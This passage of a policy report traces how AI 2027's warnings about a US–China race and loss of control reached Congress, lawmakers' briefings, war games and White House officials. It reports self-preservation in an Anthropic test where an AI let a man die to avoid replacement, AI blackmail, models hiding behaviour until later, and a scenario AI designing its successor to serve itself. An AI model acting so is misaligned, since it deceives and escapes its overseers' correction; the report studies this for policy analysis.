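| Competition | Moolenaar, LaHood, Moulton, Johnson, Torres, Hinson, Nunn | 7 |
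| Both at once | Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Moran | 3 |
| Rejection of the premise | None | 0 |
| Neither warning | Carson, Brown, Khanna | 3 |

Some placements are debatable. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, emphasized beating China so much that he could go in the competition row, which would raise its count to eight. Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, mentioned winning the AI race but spent her time on workers who might lose their jobs. Khanna asked whether the government should require outside checks on high-risk AI, which would bind American companies, but he did not say that anyone might lose control of AI. André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, asked about information warfare.

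Nobody argued that AI would fail to automate research or that progress would stay slow, so the count for rejecting the premise is zero. But Moran was the only member who raised automated research at all, and the others may have accepted the idea, doubted it or never considered it.

Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, is in the competition row even though he called for an international agreement modeled on the Geneva Conventions. He wanted it to limit what adversaries might do with AI, especially in war, and was much less concerned about Americans, who he thought were following good norms on their own. He also said the United States had to win the race first. He had warned about losing an AI arms race in a *Boston Globe* article two years earlier, so he could not have gotten the idea from AI 2027.

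In written answers to Moulton that September, Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, put stronger export controls first among the ways to pursue such norms, because they would preserve America's technological advantage and its "bargaining position." This is one way to connect competition with restraint, since a country that is ahead may be able to extract an agreement that one that is behind could not. But Moulton had in mind an agreement on the military use of AI, and neither man said that it should also stop either country from building AI it could not control.

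### Torres and Johnson on winning

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, made the purest case for competition. He said the first country to reach superintelligence "will likely emerge as the superpower of the 21st century" and set the rules for everyone else. He compared this with the race against Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb, and wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. AI 2027 also gives the leader an enormous advantage, but only if the leader controls what it has built. Beall had told the committee less than an hour earlier that the leader might not have that control, but Torres put his questions to Clark rather than Beall.

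Clark said the comparison was imperfect because private companies were building AI, but he agreed that the necessary energy and computing power should be in the United States. Torres then used his claim about superintelligence to argue for keeping tax credits for clean energy. He said China had added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024 and the United States just over 50, while a budget bill before Congress would repeal most of the credits.

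Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members." He said Beall had warned that losing the race could trigger a global crisis, and concluded, "We have got to win." Johnson treated the danger as coming only from China, but Beall had warned of a crisis if *any* nation, including the United States, built superintelligence under present conditions.

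Johnson then told Clark that safety and speed seemed to him like conflicting values, and asked how much getting safety right might hurt America's chances. Clark said that seat belts and airbags had made people more willing to buy cars, and that safer AI would likewise attract more customers around the world. He said his company had so far seen no tradeoff. Johnson said he wanted to believe this. He asked Mahnken whether putting too much weight on safety could slow the country down, and Mahnken said, "Absolutely."

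Clark and Johnson were partly talking about different things. Clark was describing products, where reliability helps sales. Johnson's question matters more for a company deciding whether to stop using an AI that does most of its research. At OpenBrain's pace in AI 2027, a few weeks of checking could set the company back by what would ordinarily be years of progress, a far greater loss than a carmaker takes by adding airbags. Mowshowitz thought Clark was right about the present, but expected far more real tradeoffs later.

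Clark did not hold to his answer either. Near the end of the hearing, Khanna asked him about mandatory outside verification, and Clark said the question illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible." He thought it was too early to require anything because experts first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year, before powerful AI arrived.

Beall had suggested another way to handle the tradeoff when Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked whether a patchwork of state laws would hold America back. He said that the two countries' relative speed was what mattered, and that the United States could keep its lead by adopting federal safeguards and continuing to accelerate while also slowing China down. Under this approach, the United States can adopt safeguards without risking its lead only if the measures against China work. Beall himself had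 told the committee that smugglers got about 100,000 advanced chips into China the previous year despite export controls.

### Krishnamoorthi's rogue AI and the AGI Safety Act

After playing his clip of the rogue AI army in *The Matrix*, Krishnamoorthi warned of China's push to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us." It is unclear whether he expected the AGI or the Chinese government to do the surveilling. The difference matters because a government that dominates AGI controls it, whereas nobody controls the machines in the film.

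A minute later, Krishnamoorthi said more clearly that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe." An OpenAI scientist had reportedly talked of building a bunker before releasing AGI, and Krishnamoorthi said people should build safer AI instead. He announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to humans. He also pressed Clark about an Anthropic test in which an AI chose to let a man die to avoid being replaced, and Clark confirmed it.

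He belongs in the row for both warnings because he said that American AI could be dangerous, used an American example and proposed a rule for American companies. But he did not say what should happen if those companies waited and Chinese ones went ahead, the problem that had stopped Vance.

The bill had two further difficulties. Mowshowitz agreed that AGI ought to be aligned, but pointed out that nobody knew how to ensure it. Taken literally, the requirement would have kept AGI off the market until researchers solved that problem, while a weaker version would have let companies claim compliance that nobody could check. Krishnamoorthi also spoke of releasing AGI, but in AI 2027 Agent-4 does its damage inside OpenBrain, so a rule that applied only to released products would come too late.

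### Dunn, Moran and Tokuda on losing control

Dunn had read about the blackmail experiment in Clark's newsletter. He said the idea that his computer could turn on him was disturbing, and asked Clark whether he should worry. Clark said no, because AI companies do this research, publish it and increasingly work on it with the government. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese AI could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said it could, and that one of his teams would need about a month to test a model for such hidden behavior, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

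He had reason not to, since, as Mowshowitz noted, publishing evidence of a problem does not explain why people shouldn't worry about it. Despite his concern, Dunn did not ask for limits on American AI. He next asked about mistakes Congress might make and red lines for China, and when Mahnken warned against overregulation, Dunn said it had worried him too.

Moran came closest to the central idea of AI 2027. He said that AI systems in effect write their own rules, and would soon be able to do their own research and development, sometimes in ways "that we can't control." Yet he asked how the United States could best harness automated research while keeping Chinese systems from gaining the same ability.

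Clark replied that intelligence agencies needed to find out whether Chinese systems could do AI research, and that American companies and officials needed to study the risks at home. He said that an AI that occasionally tries to blackmail people should not design its successor, so anyone who neglected safety in automated research would lose the race. In AI 2027, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Clark did not mention the scenario, and his blackmail example came from his own company's test, so he may not have had it in mind.

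His answer connects the two warnings, but only by assuming that a careless country would lose the race. Such a country might instead win and then lose control of what it had built. Beall was warning about that outcome, and a government that cared only about rivals would not anticipate it.

Moran also asked Beall for the red line that China must not cross. Beall answered that the danger starts when an AI can "take control of its own destiny" and build its successors. He did not limit this to Chinese AI, and he wanted the US government involved in testing. Moran fully agreed, said the red line reminded him of when America became a superpower, and repeated that America had to win. He seems to have taken a limit meant for everyone as a goal for America to reach first. A year later he supported a domestic restraint, a bill with Rep. Ted Lieu that would require developers to be able to shut down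 their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, was the only member who pursued the warning about losing control of AI without making it mainly about China. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether the consequences could be global even if America kept control of its own. She then asked whether "a loss of control by any nation-state, including our own" could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with.

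Tokuda's question weakens the case for racing, because winning would not make America safe if either a rival's AI or its own could escape. DeepCent's AI betrays Beijing in both endings of AI 2027, but Tokuda probably got the idea from Beall. She credited him with describing superintelligence as an existential threat, and he used that word in his written statement but not in his opening remarks.

Tokuda reached the subject only after asking about budget cuts and who should pay for infrastructure. By then her time had run out, and she requested written answers from the witnesses. Clark's written answers respond to Moulton and to Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat who asked about DeepSeek, testing, export controls and the government's use of AI, but they include no reply to Tokuda's question.

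### Two accounts of the same morning

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said members had shown "situational awareness that would have been unthinkable just months ago." As evidence, it quoted Krishnamoorthi on the AGI Safety Act, Tokuda on losing control and Johnson on how frightened the committee must be. It acknowledged that the hearing had focused on beating China, but said members had also given safety substantial attention. Its outlook was "cautiously optimistic," though it noted that a similar burst of concern had occurred in spring 2023.

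Mowshowitz thought most of the discussion assumed that what mattered was whether democracies won. He complained that members often measured winning by market share and had no account of how any of it worked. He also faulted Clark for avoiding chances to say how serious the danger was. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, had asked how Anthropic handled conflicts of interest, given that some of its staff came from the Biden administration and from Open Philanthropy, a foundation. Clark told her, "We have a simple goal," which was to win the race and make reliable technology. Mowshowitz understood the political pressure on Clark but found the answer deeply disappointing.

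Seven of the fourteen speakers stressed only competition and four raised the loss of control, which supports Mowshowitz's view of the hearing's overall balance. Transformer's choice of quotations also made some members sound more worried about safety than they were. It cut off Johnson's remark just before he mentioned winning, and quoted Moulton's proposal for an agreement without his insistence that America win first.

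But Transformer's main claim was that Congress had changed, and Mowshowitz largely agreed. He called several questions excellent, said that a discussion of real AGI issues was unusual for Congress, and ended with "It's a start." He also quoted the commentator Peter Wildeford, who called it the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. One hearing cannot establish a trend, and all three hoped to see one. If members had become more worried, their remarks suggest that Anthropic's experiments were a cause. Krishnamoorthi and Dunn both relied on these experiments, which let them cite something that had actually happened, though only in a test.

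Other accounts of the hearing emphasized different parts of it. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* featured Johnson's question about the tradeoff between safety and speed. Nimitz Tech's newsletter summary, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), made automated AI research one of its three highlights, although only one member had asked about it. The summary also misattributed to Khanna Beall's warning that AI could make people "unemployable," so anyone using it to classify the members would have misjudged Khanna.

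### What became of the bills

The first decision concerned a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress was considering as part of the budget bill. LaHood and Moulton had discussed it with the witnesses. Moulton opposed taking away the states' power to act, and Clark said that with so little time left, Congress should leave states that power unless it passed a federal framework. When Mowshowitz wrote about the hearing the following week, the moratorium was no longer in the bill. The hearing probably had little to do with its removal, because several Republican senators and at least one governor were already fighting the moratorium, as Transformer reported.

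Two bills on chips made less progress. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the hearing, promoted his Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips and report any that were diverted. Beall recommended the Remote Access Security Act, which would stop Chinese users from renting restricted chips through the cloud. The House left both out of the annual defense bill it passed that September, according to Akin Gump's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). The defense bill did include an amendment from Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, for a Pentagon study of tools to counter hostile AI.

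Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act on the day of the hearing. U.S. Congress' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) lists LaHood and Torres as fellow sponsors, and Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters led the Senate version. Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) explains that the bill would have a federal council keep a public list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would restrict federal agencies from using the listed AI. In September 2026, PolicySoup's *H.R. 4142 (119th) Legislative Design* still listed the House bill as in committee.

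The government adopted much of its substance anyway. The fiscal 2026 defense act bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek or from any of the same four countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* reports that the act also keeps DeepSeek out of the intelligence agencies. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek from all federal civilian agencies' computer systems. Moolenaar addressed the order in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

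These bans keep American data away from Beijing, but they do nothing about an American company losing control of its AI. They also don't burden American developers, and may even win them customers. The chip bills would have put new burdens on American firms, which may help explain why they were harder to advance, even with a committee intent on beating China.

The same defense act set up a steering committee of senior national security officials to make policy on AGI. This is the closest Congress came to the preparation Beall had asked for, though he had described a testing program rather than a policy committee, and there is no evidence that his testimony led to the committee.

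Krishnamoorthi does not appear to have introduced the AGI Safety Act. A later LessWrong post, *You get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress*, invited readers to help with the bill and said he had not yet introduced it. No text seems to have become public. Of the bills members promoted that morning, only this one would have stopped an American company from releasing an AI system because the system itself might be dangerous.

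## Briefings and war games: how the scenarios reached policymakers

When House members discussed losing control of AI in June 2025, those who named a source for the idea cited a witness, a newsletter or a company's experiment. Officials who have heard of AI 2027 probably also learned of it secondhand, since a busy official has more time for a one-page summary, a 45-minute briefing or an afternoon's war game than for a long story with technical appendices. Whoever prepares the short version decides which of the story's two warnings to include.

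### Summaries of AI 2027

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published its summary on April 3, 2025, the same day as the scenario. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, had founded the center, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, so the center was not a neutral intermediary. The center's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025) credited the forecast to a team of experts including a former OpenAI researcher, but did not mention Larsen.

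The Center summarized the plot in four steps. AI agents are expensive and error-prone at first, then become useful for AI research, match the best human experts at it, and finally make breakthroughs faster and more cheaply than people can. By late 2027 a single data center can hold tens of thousands of AI researchers, and even the best human researchers only watch. The AI is extremely good at persuasion and at designing biological weapons, and it might escape. Governments and companies then have to decide whether to pause, push ahead to keep the lead, or attack their rivals.

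The summary stops at that decision and describes neither ending, so its readers would not learn that pushing ahead to keep the lead gets nearly everyone killed in the scenario. It covers misalignment in half a sentence, which states that the AI's abilities and "motivations" have outrun safety measures but doesn't explain how an AI would come to have motivations its developers didn't want.

The Center was more explicit about the lead, writing that once AI does years of research in weeks, small advantages will "become an insurmountable lead within a few months." AI 2027 supports the first half of this claim better than the second, since OpenBrain temporarily loses its lead in one ending and DeepCent builds its own superintelligence in the other. An official who believed that a few months' lead would permanently decide the contest would have a strong reason never to pause, which the Center presumably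 did not intend.

However, the Center asked for national security audits of the most advanced AI systems, data from AI companies on cyber incidents, and faster research into explaining how AI works. It had already sent these recommendations to the Trump administration for its AI Action Plan, and the scenario gave it a new argument for them. It also said the country should act whether superintelligence was one year away or ten, so readers who found 2027 too early could still support the requests. The Center did not say what the government should do if an American system failed its audit while a rival was two months behind.

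Other short versions included different details. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who later took part in a war game based on the scenario, wrote in a few sentences that AI becomes better than the best human researchers at building AI, and that things then go "extremely terribly for humanity (or not)," depending on choices by groups such as the American and Chinese governments. His version keeps both endings but leaves out the lead. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, has a resource page that lists the scenario's supporting forecasts, including those on security and on the AI's goals. The page also notes that the project's money comes mainly from philanthropy and research grants, which is useful to an official who suspects that AI companies are promoting their own products.

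### What happened when ControlAI briefed lawmakers

Kokotajlo and colleagues also presented their work in person, including at the Federation of American Scientists, which advises the government on science policy. They did not describe how that audience responded. García Martínez (2025) gave a much fuller account of briefing lawmakers in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, though most of it concerns Britain. It covers meetings she led between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. AI 2027 came out only six weeks before the end of that period, and she didn't mention it, even in her list of recommended reading. Her account is a useful comparison because she warned lawmakers about losing control of AI but said little about a race.

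García Martínez met more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Two ControlAI staff members usually attended, and a briefing lasted about 45 minutes. She estimated that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks such as drafting a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes.

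American offices may not have been much better informed. García Martínez's later post, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, quotes an advocate in Washington who writes as Mass_Driver. In February 2025 the advocate met a member of Congress who didn't know that people can't simply look inside a language model and read how it works. In April, the month AI 2027 appeared, the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data center was. People with so little background would need a lot of help to follow the scenario's account of research multipliers and stolen weights.

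García Martínez tried to back every claim she made to lawmakers with outside evidence. She showed them the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, along with the list of scientists and company heads who had signed it. She explained that developers grow AI systems rather than writing them line by line, and cited experiments in which models schemed against their users. She compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them. She also brought a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87 percent of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

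The lawmakers mostly questioned whether the danger was real and whether anyone could do anything about it. Some suspected that company heads were exaggerating how powerful AI was in order to attract investors. García Martínez replied that scientists with nothing to sell, and employees who had risked millions of dollars in shares, were giving the same warning. One parliamentarian expected a company's board to stop any project that was too dangerous. Others asked how governments that couldn't keep videos of suicides off the internet would manage something as powerful as AI. Many assumed that if an AI behaved badly, an engineer must have programmed it to.

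China is missing from this list. When a reader asked why, García Martínez replied in the comments on the LessWrong copy of her post, *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*, that China did come up in meetings but she had not tried to cover every question. She added that she thought racing to build a technology nobody understands was neither desirable nor inevitable, and that ControlAI was looking for another approach. That is a reason to want everyone to stop, but it doesn't answer Vance's question about what happens if America stops and China does not. She did not report how lawmakers responded when she gave this answer.

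One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly. She chose this measure because parliamentarians are too polite to say that a meeting was a waste of time, so public support is a much better test than their compliments. The four-sentence statement they signed mentions the risk of extinction, contrasts useful specialized AI with superintelligence that would "compromise national and global security," and calls for binding British rules on the most powerful systems. It does not mention people losing control of AI or what to do about China. A lawmaker who feared terrorists with AI-designed viruses could sign it as readily as one who feared an AI like Agent-4.

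By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, and the statement had more than 100 supporters. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a later assessment by members of the Torchbearer Community, a ControlAI ally, lgonza counted 125 supporters by May 2026. Of the politicians who had not backed the cause before a meeting, lgonza found that about 48.5 percent later signed.

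All these figures come from the campaigners or their friends, as lgonza acknowledged. They also describe people who had agreed to a meeting, and there was no comparison group of similar lawmakers who heard a different message. García Martínez wrote that support became much easier to win after the first 40 or 50 names, when signatories began introducing their colleagues, so some later signers may have trusted a colleague more than they trusted the argument.

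A few supporters did more than sign. In March 2026 a cross-party group of British MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centers or AI systems shut down in an emergency. Because it would bind companies in Britain, the amendment is better evidence than a signature that its sponsors took the loss-of-control warning seriously, but Parliament had not considered it by early May. ControlAI had much less access to the ministers who make policy. lgonza found about one documented meeting between ministers and ControlAI from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with at least 530 for the AI industry and its supporters.

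Results from London may not carry over to Washington. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a British legislator who calls for strict rules has little national lead to lose, while a member of Congress who signed the same statement would be asking American companies to risk their lead.

ControlAI has been trying its approach in Congress since mid-2025. lgonza reported that in about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices, but did not report how many took a public position. ControlAI mentions China directly when it tells Americans that nobody should build superintelligence, including American companies and "foreign adversaries like China." But the group's description of its American work does not explain how the United States could get China to comply.

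Briefings by people without a campaign to promote can cover topics further from both warnings. In 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable, "Artificial Intelligence and American Power," with AI executives and academics. According to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the military's use of AI in the war with Iran and the technology's effects on energy and the climate.

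### How the AI 2027 war game works

In a war game, officials have to make the decisions that they would only hear about in a briefing. The AI Futures Project developed its version, which it calls a tabletop exercise, before the scenario. More than a dozen early sessions, with hundreds of people, helped the project write AI 2027. By the time its website described the exercise, the project had run it more than 30 times and was inviting people working on AI policy to take part.

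Eight to fourteen people play the game for about four hours. The original version begins in April 2027 in the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The authors chose this moment because they considered it the last part of their forecast that was anywhere near robust. They thought major government intervention was unlikely before then, but expected governments to consider extreme measures afterward, and left the players to choose those measures.

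*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a later version that begins in January 2028. One player is the US government, another is China, and others play the leading company's executives, its safety team, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months. The players announce what they will do, and a facilitator called "Reality" decides what happens, rolling dice when the result is uncertain.

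In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler described an afternoon spent playing the AI, across the table from players acting as the US president and the president's chief of staff. Another player represented the entire AI safety community. A dice roll determines the AI's values, and Adler's roll gave him an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it had to pick one. He had to invent its schemes himself and admitted that a real superintelligence would have better ones.

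The game presents the two warnings differently. In the original version, China has the stolen AI at the start of every session, so everyone plays a race, but dice decide whether the AI is misaligned. A player might therefore leave believing that a race is certain and a loss of control only possible. But the player who acts as the AI may have to deceive everyone else, which could make misalignment easier to imagine than any summary does. In one session, the other players grew alarmed when the AI seemed to be hiding its abilities, and learned only afterward that it was aligned and had been trying to give the world a smooth transition.

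Congressional staffers have played the war game, along with journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The AI Futures Project does not say how many staffers played, which offices they worked for or what they thought of it. Outsiders can't easily find out, because some sessions follow the Chatham House rule, under which players may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Adler says in his title that the game changed how he thinks, but he already believed that nobody knew how to make AI reliably do what people want, so the reaction of a staffer who doubted this would be a better test of whether the game changes minds.

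### How often players race

The AI Futures Project describes the results of its war games but gives no counts. It says most sessions end with somebody building superintelligence. Cyberattacks always occur, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. This suggests that players seldom stop AI development altogether, but it doesn't show how often they slow it down, since both endings of AI 2027, including the slowdown ending, lead to superintelligence.

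Results can depend heavily on the instructions for playing each government. In one variant, a competent American president who takes the danger seriously leads an international agreement to pause, and in one such session the humans won easily. In another variant, China's leaders are cautious and everyone else acts as the players expect they would in reality. The AIs easily won a session of this variant because China had nothing to offer an American government and company that weren't afraid of a takeover. Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed for a deal earlier and harder. A staffer who played both variants would have seen Vance's problem from each side, but these were single games, and a player's willingness to sign a treaty on China's behalf is only a guess about Beijing.

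Intelligence Rising, an older game about the same kind of race, is better documented. Its teams usually represent governments and AI companies. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported their conclusion that a race between companies "generally emerges," with firms stressing safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. In the games, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used force to stop the leader. "Generally" is imprecise, and facilitators' impressions are less reliable than a count of each team's decisions. But the pattern matches AI 2027, in which officials plan strikes on Chinese data centers.

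Other games have reached more senior people, though they usually involve a different crisis. In games run by RAND, a research organization that often works for the US government, every player acts as a senior member of the National Security Council, so nobody plays China or the AI. The players recommend a course of action to the president.

| Exercise | Roles | Crisis | Published number of sessions |
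|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Governments, a company, the public, the AIs | Automated AI research after a Chinese theft | More than 30 |
| Intelligence Rising | Governments and AI companies | A race to transformative AI | 43 |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | Senior US security officials | A US–China race | 6 |
| RAND, Viral Uplift | Senior US security officials | A pandemic from an AI-designed virus | 10 |
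| RAND Europe and partners | European cabinet members | AI-enabled cyber misuse | 3 |

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on the six sessions of the race scenario. Matt Chessen, who co-wrote it, is also among the people AI 2027 thanks for comments. Players often favored more investment in AI and looser rules on energy, as someone would who had absorbed only the message about competition. However, they were discussing options prepared by their fictional staffs, so the options the designers chose to include may explain part of the result.

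*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same format to a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. The 119 participants included senior government officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated crises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, played by fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a day of AI scenarios in spring 2025. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios.

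Members of Congress got their own war game in July 2026, about a crisis over Taiwan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran it for members and staff of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that they weighed how to respond to AI-backed Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. In such a game, AI is a weapon under its owner's control, so a player could learn a great deal about defending railways and ports without having to consider whether an American AI might stop obeying Americans.

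### Whether the framing changes the response

An experiment could test this by randomly giving officials one of two versions of a scenario, one in which a rival gets ahead and one in which AI escapes control, and comparing the policies they support. None of the briefings or games described here did this, so they don't show how much either framing affected the policies officials supported.

The closest the briefings come to this is García Martínez's advice on how to begin. She thought that quoting the experts who had said AI could cause extinction worked far better than saying so outright, because lawmakers no longer had to rely on a stranger's authority. Both openings carry the same warning, and her preference was an experienced campaigner's judgment. She also learned to distrust early feedback. Staffers and MPs had told her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction,"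 but more than 100 parliamentarians did. A milder statement might still have attracted more names, or the same names sooner.

RAND came closer to a comparison by running several crises in the same format, including the race, the pandemic, and a scenario called Robot Insurgency, for which it held four sessions. If players in the race scenario asked for faster construction and players in the others asked for limits on developers, that would suggest that officials respond to whichever danger they are shown. It would not isolate the effect of the framing, though, because the groups contained different people and each crisis came with its own list of options.

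The AI Futures Project already rolls dice to set the AI's values in each game. If it also randomized whether China starts with the stolen model, and recorded when the American president in each game chose to slow down, a few dozen more games would give a first estimate of how much the race itself discourages a pause.

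## White House officials, from dismissal to model reviews

While congressional staffers played war games about an AI takeover, the White House officials in charge of AI policy publicly dismissed the idea. In 2025 and early 2026, David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan and Michael Kratsios variously called fears of advanced AI wrong, harmful and speculative. But by the spring of 2026, the administration wanted to examine powerful new models before companies released them. If a scenario changed policy anywhere in Washington, the effect should be visible in this shift.

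### Sacks's case against a takeoff

David Sacks, a technology investor and podcast host, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong," as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the full post.

Sacks wrote that doomers had expected the leading AI model to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence." He said that instead, the leading models had similar scores on standard tests and companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought would be impossible if any of them had achieved a rapid takeoff. Models were also developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics. He was pleased that five American companies were competing, because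 competition helped America win the AI race and kept any one company from controlling everything. He thought the most likely dystopia was an alliance of corporations and the state that used AI for censorship.

He did not name AI 2027, but the prediction he attacked resembles its plot. However, the scenario also describes a crowded market at this stage, well before its takeoff. By early 2026 in the scenario, several competitors have released models that match or beat OpenBrain's public model, Agent-0. A reader who fully believed AI 2027 would therefore have expected roughly what Sacks saw in August 2025. His evidence showed that a takeoff had not happened yet, but Kokotajlo and colleagues had not predicted one by that date.

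Sacks made a better argument further down, writing that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and that people had to give them context, prompt them heavily and check what they produced. A system with those limits could not run a research laboratory by itself. But Sacks used the point to argue that people were exaggerating job losses, and did not discuss AI research. He also conceded that the race was "highly dynamic" and that the situation could change.

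Sacks talked constantly about winning, but he meant something different by it than AI 2027 does. On his podcast in the spring of 2025, he defined winning as the whole world consolidating "around the American tech stack," according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). A country could come second in this contest for customers without disaster. This definition also explains why he wanted looser controls on chip sales to China. In AI 2027, computing power largely decides which country leads, so anyone who expected a takeoff soon would be reluctant to sell a rival more of it. When the administration resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, it angered national security experts, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes. Sacks's position on chips fits his rejection of the premise much better than a fear that China would automate research first.

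He later attacked the people giving the warning. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 he blamed a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" for turning the public against AI. By January 2026 he was equating calls for more safety measures with deliberately abandoning the race, according to Fortune (2026). Neither charge bears on whether the warning is true, since a warning can be well funded or discouraging and still be accurate.

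### Krishnan and Kratsios

Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, reached the same conclusion as Sacks that August, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong." He did not name AI 2027 and promised to explain his reasoning separately. Many people had found GPT-5 underwhelming, and a weak release is reasonable evidence that AGI is not a few months away. But it is much weaker evidence about the next three years, the period that matters for policy.

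Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was less interested in whether the forecasts were right. In October 2025 he gave a remote interview to Statecraft (2025), a policy newsletter, for a conference in Berkeley. The interviewer said the venue's hosts were more worried about AI than he was and asked what he would say to them. Kratsios replied that the administration was committed to delivering the benefits of technology and that America was in a race with people whose values were very different. He said it was a mistake to think that Americans could control what happened at home and that "the rest of the world is going to play along."

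Five months earlier, Vance had given much the same reason for doubting a pause. Kratsios went further and used it as a reply to people who fear AI itself. It is an answer to people who want America to stop alone, but it doesn't address the worry that American companies might lose control of their own systems, except to suggest that China might lose control of its systems too.

At an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that too many international forums maintained "a general atmosphere of fear," and gave a United Nations dialogue on AI governance as his example. He did not mention AI 2027 or any other scenario. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought fear had held back for decades, and said that a focus on "speculative risks" protected established companies and shut poor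 countries out. He also warned of "tyrannical control," by which he meant control by governments and bureaucracies in the name of safety. Like Sacks, he worried more about the people who might regulate AI than about AI escaping human control.

He also said that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI." This is hard to reconcile with his answer in Berkeley. If the problem with restraint is that other countries won't join in, an international agreement is the obvious way to get them to, and he had ruled out one form of it. He left room for deals between individual governments, which became important later in the year.

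Kratsios shared part of AI 2027's premise, since he expected AI to accelerate research. He told Statecraft that it would probably be the greatest unlock for science "in the history of the world." But he didn't apply this to research on AI itself, and faster AI research is what causes the takeoff in AI 2027.

### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its national strategy, the AI Action Plan, on July 23, 2025, less than four months after AI 2027. The plan's cover carries the words "Winning the Race." When Trump released it, he called America "the country that started the AI race," according to The Nation (2025), a magazine strongly critical of the plan.

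Kratsios told Statecraft that the plan contained almost a hundred actions in three groups: removing obstacles to innovation, speeding up the construction of data centers and power plants, and exporting American AI so that other countries came to rely on it. He was still using the plan's race title in January 2026, when he testified to a House subcommittee in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (Kratsios, 2026).

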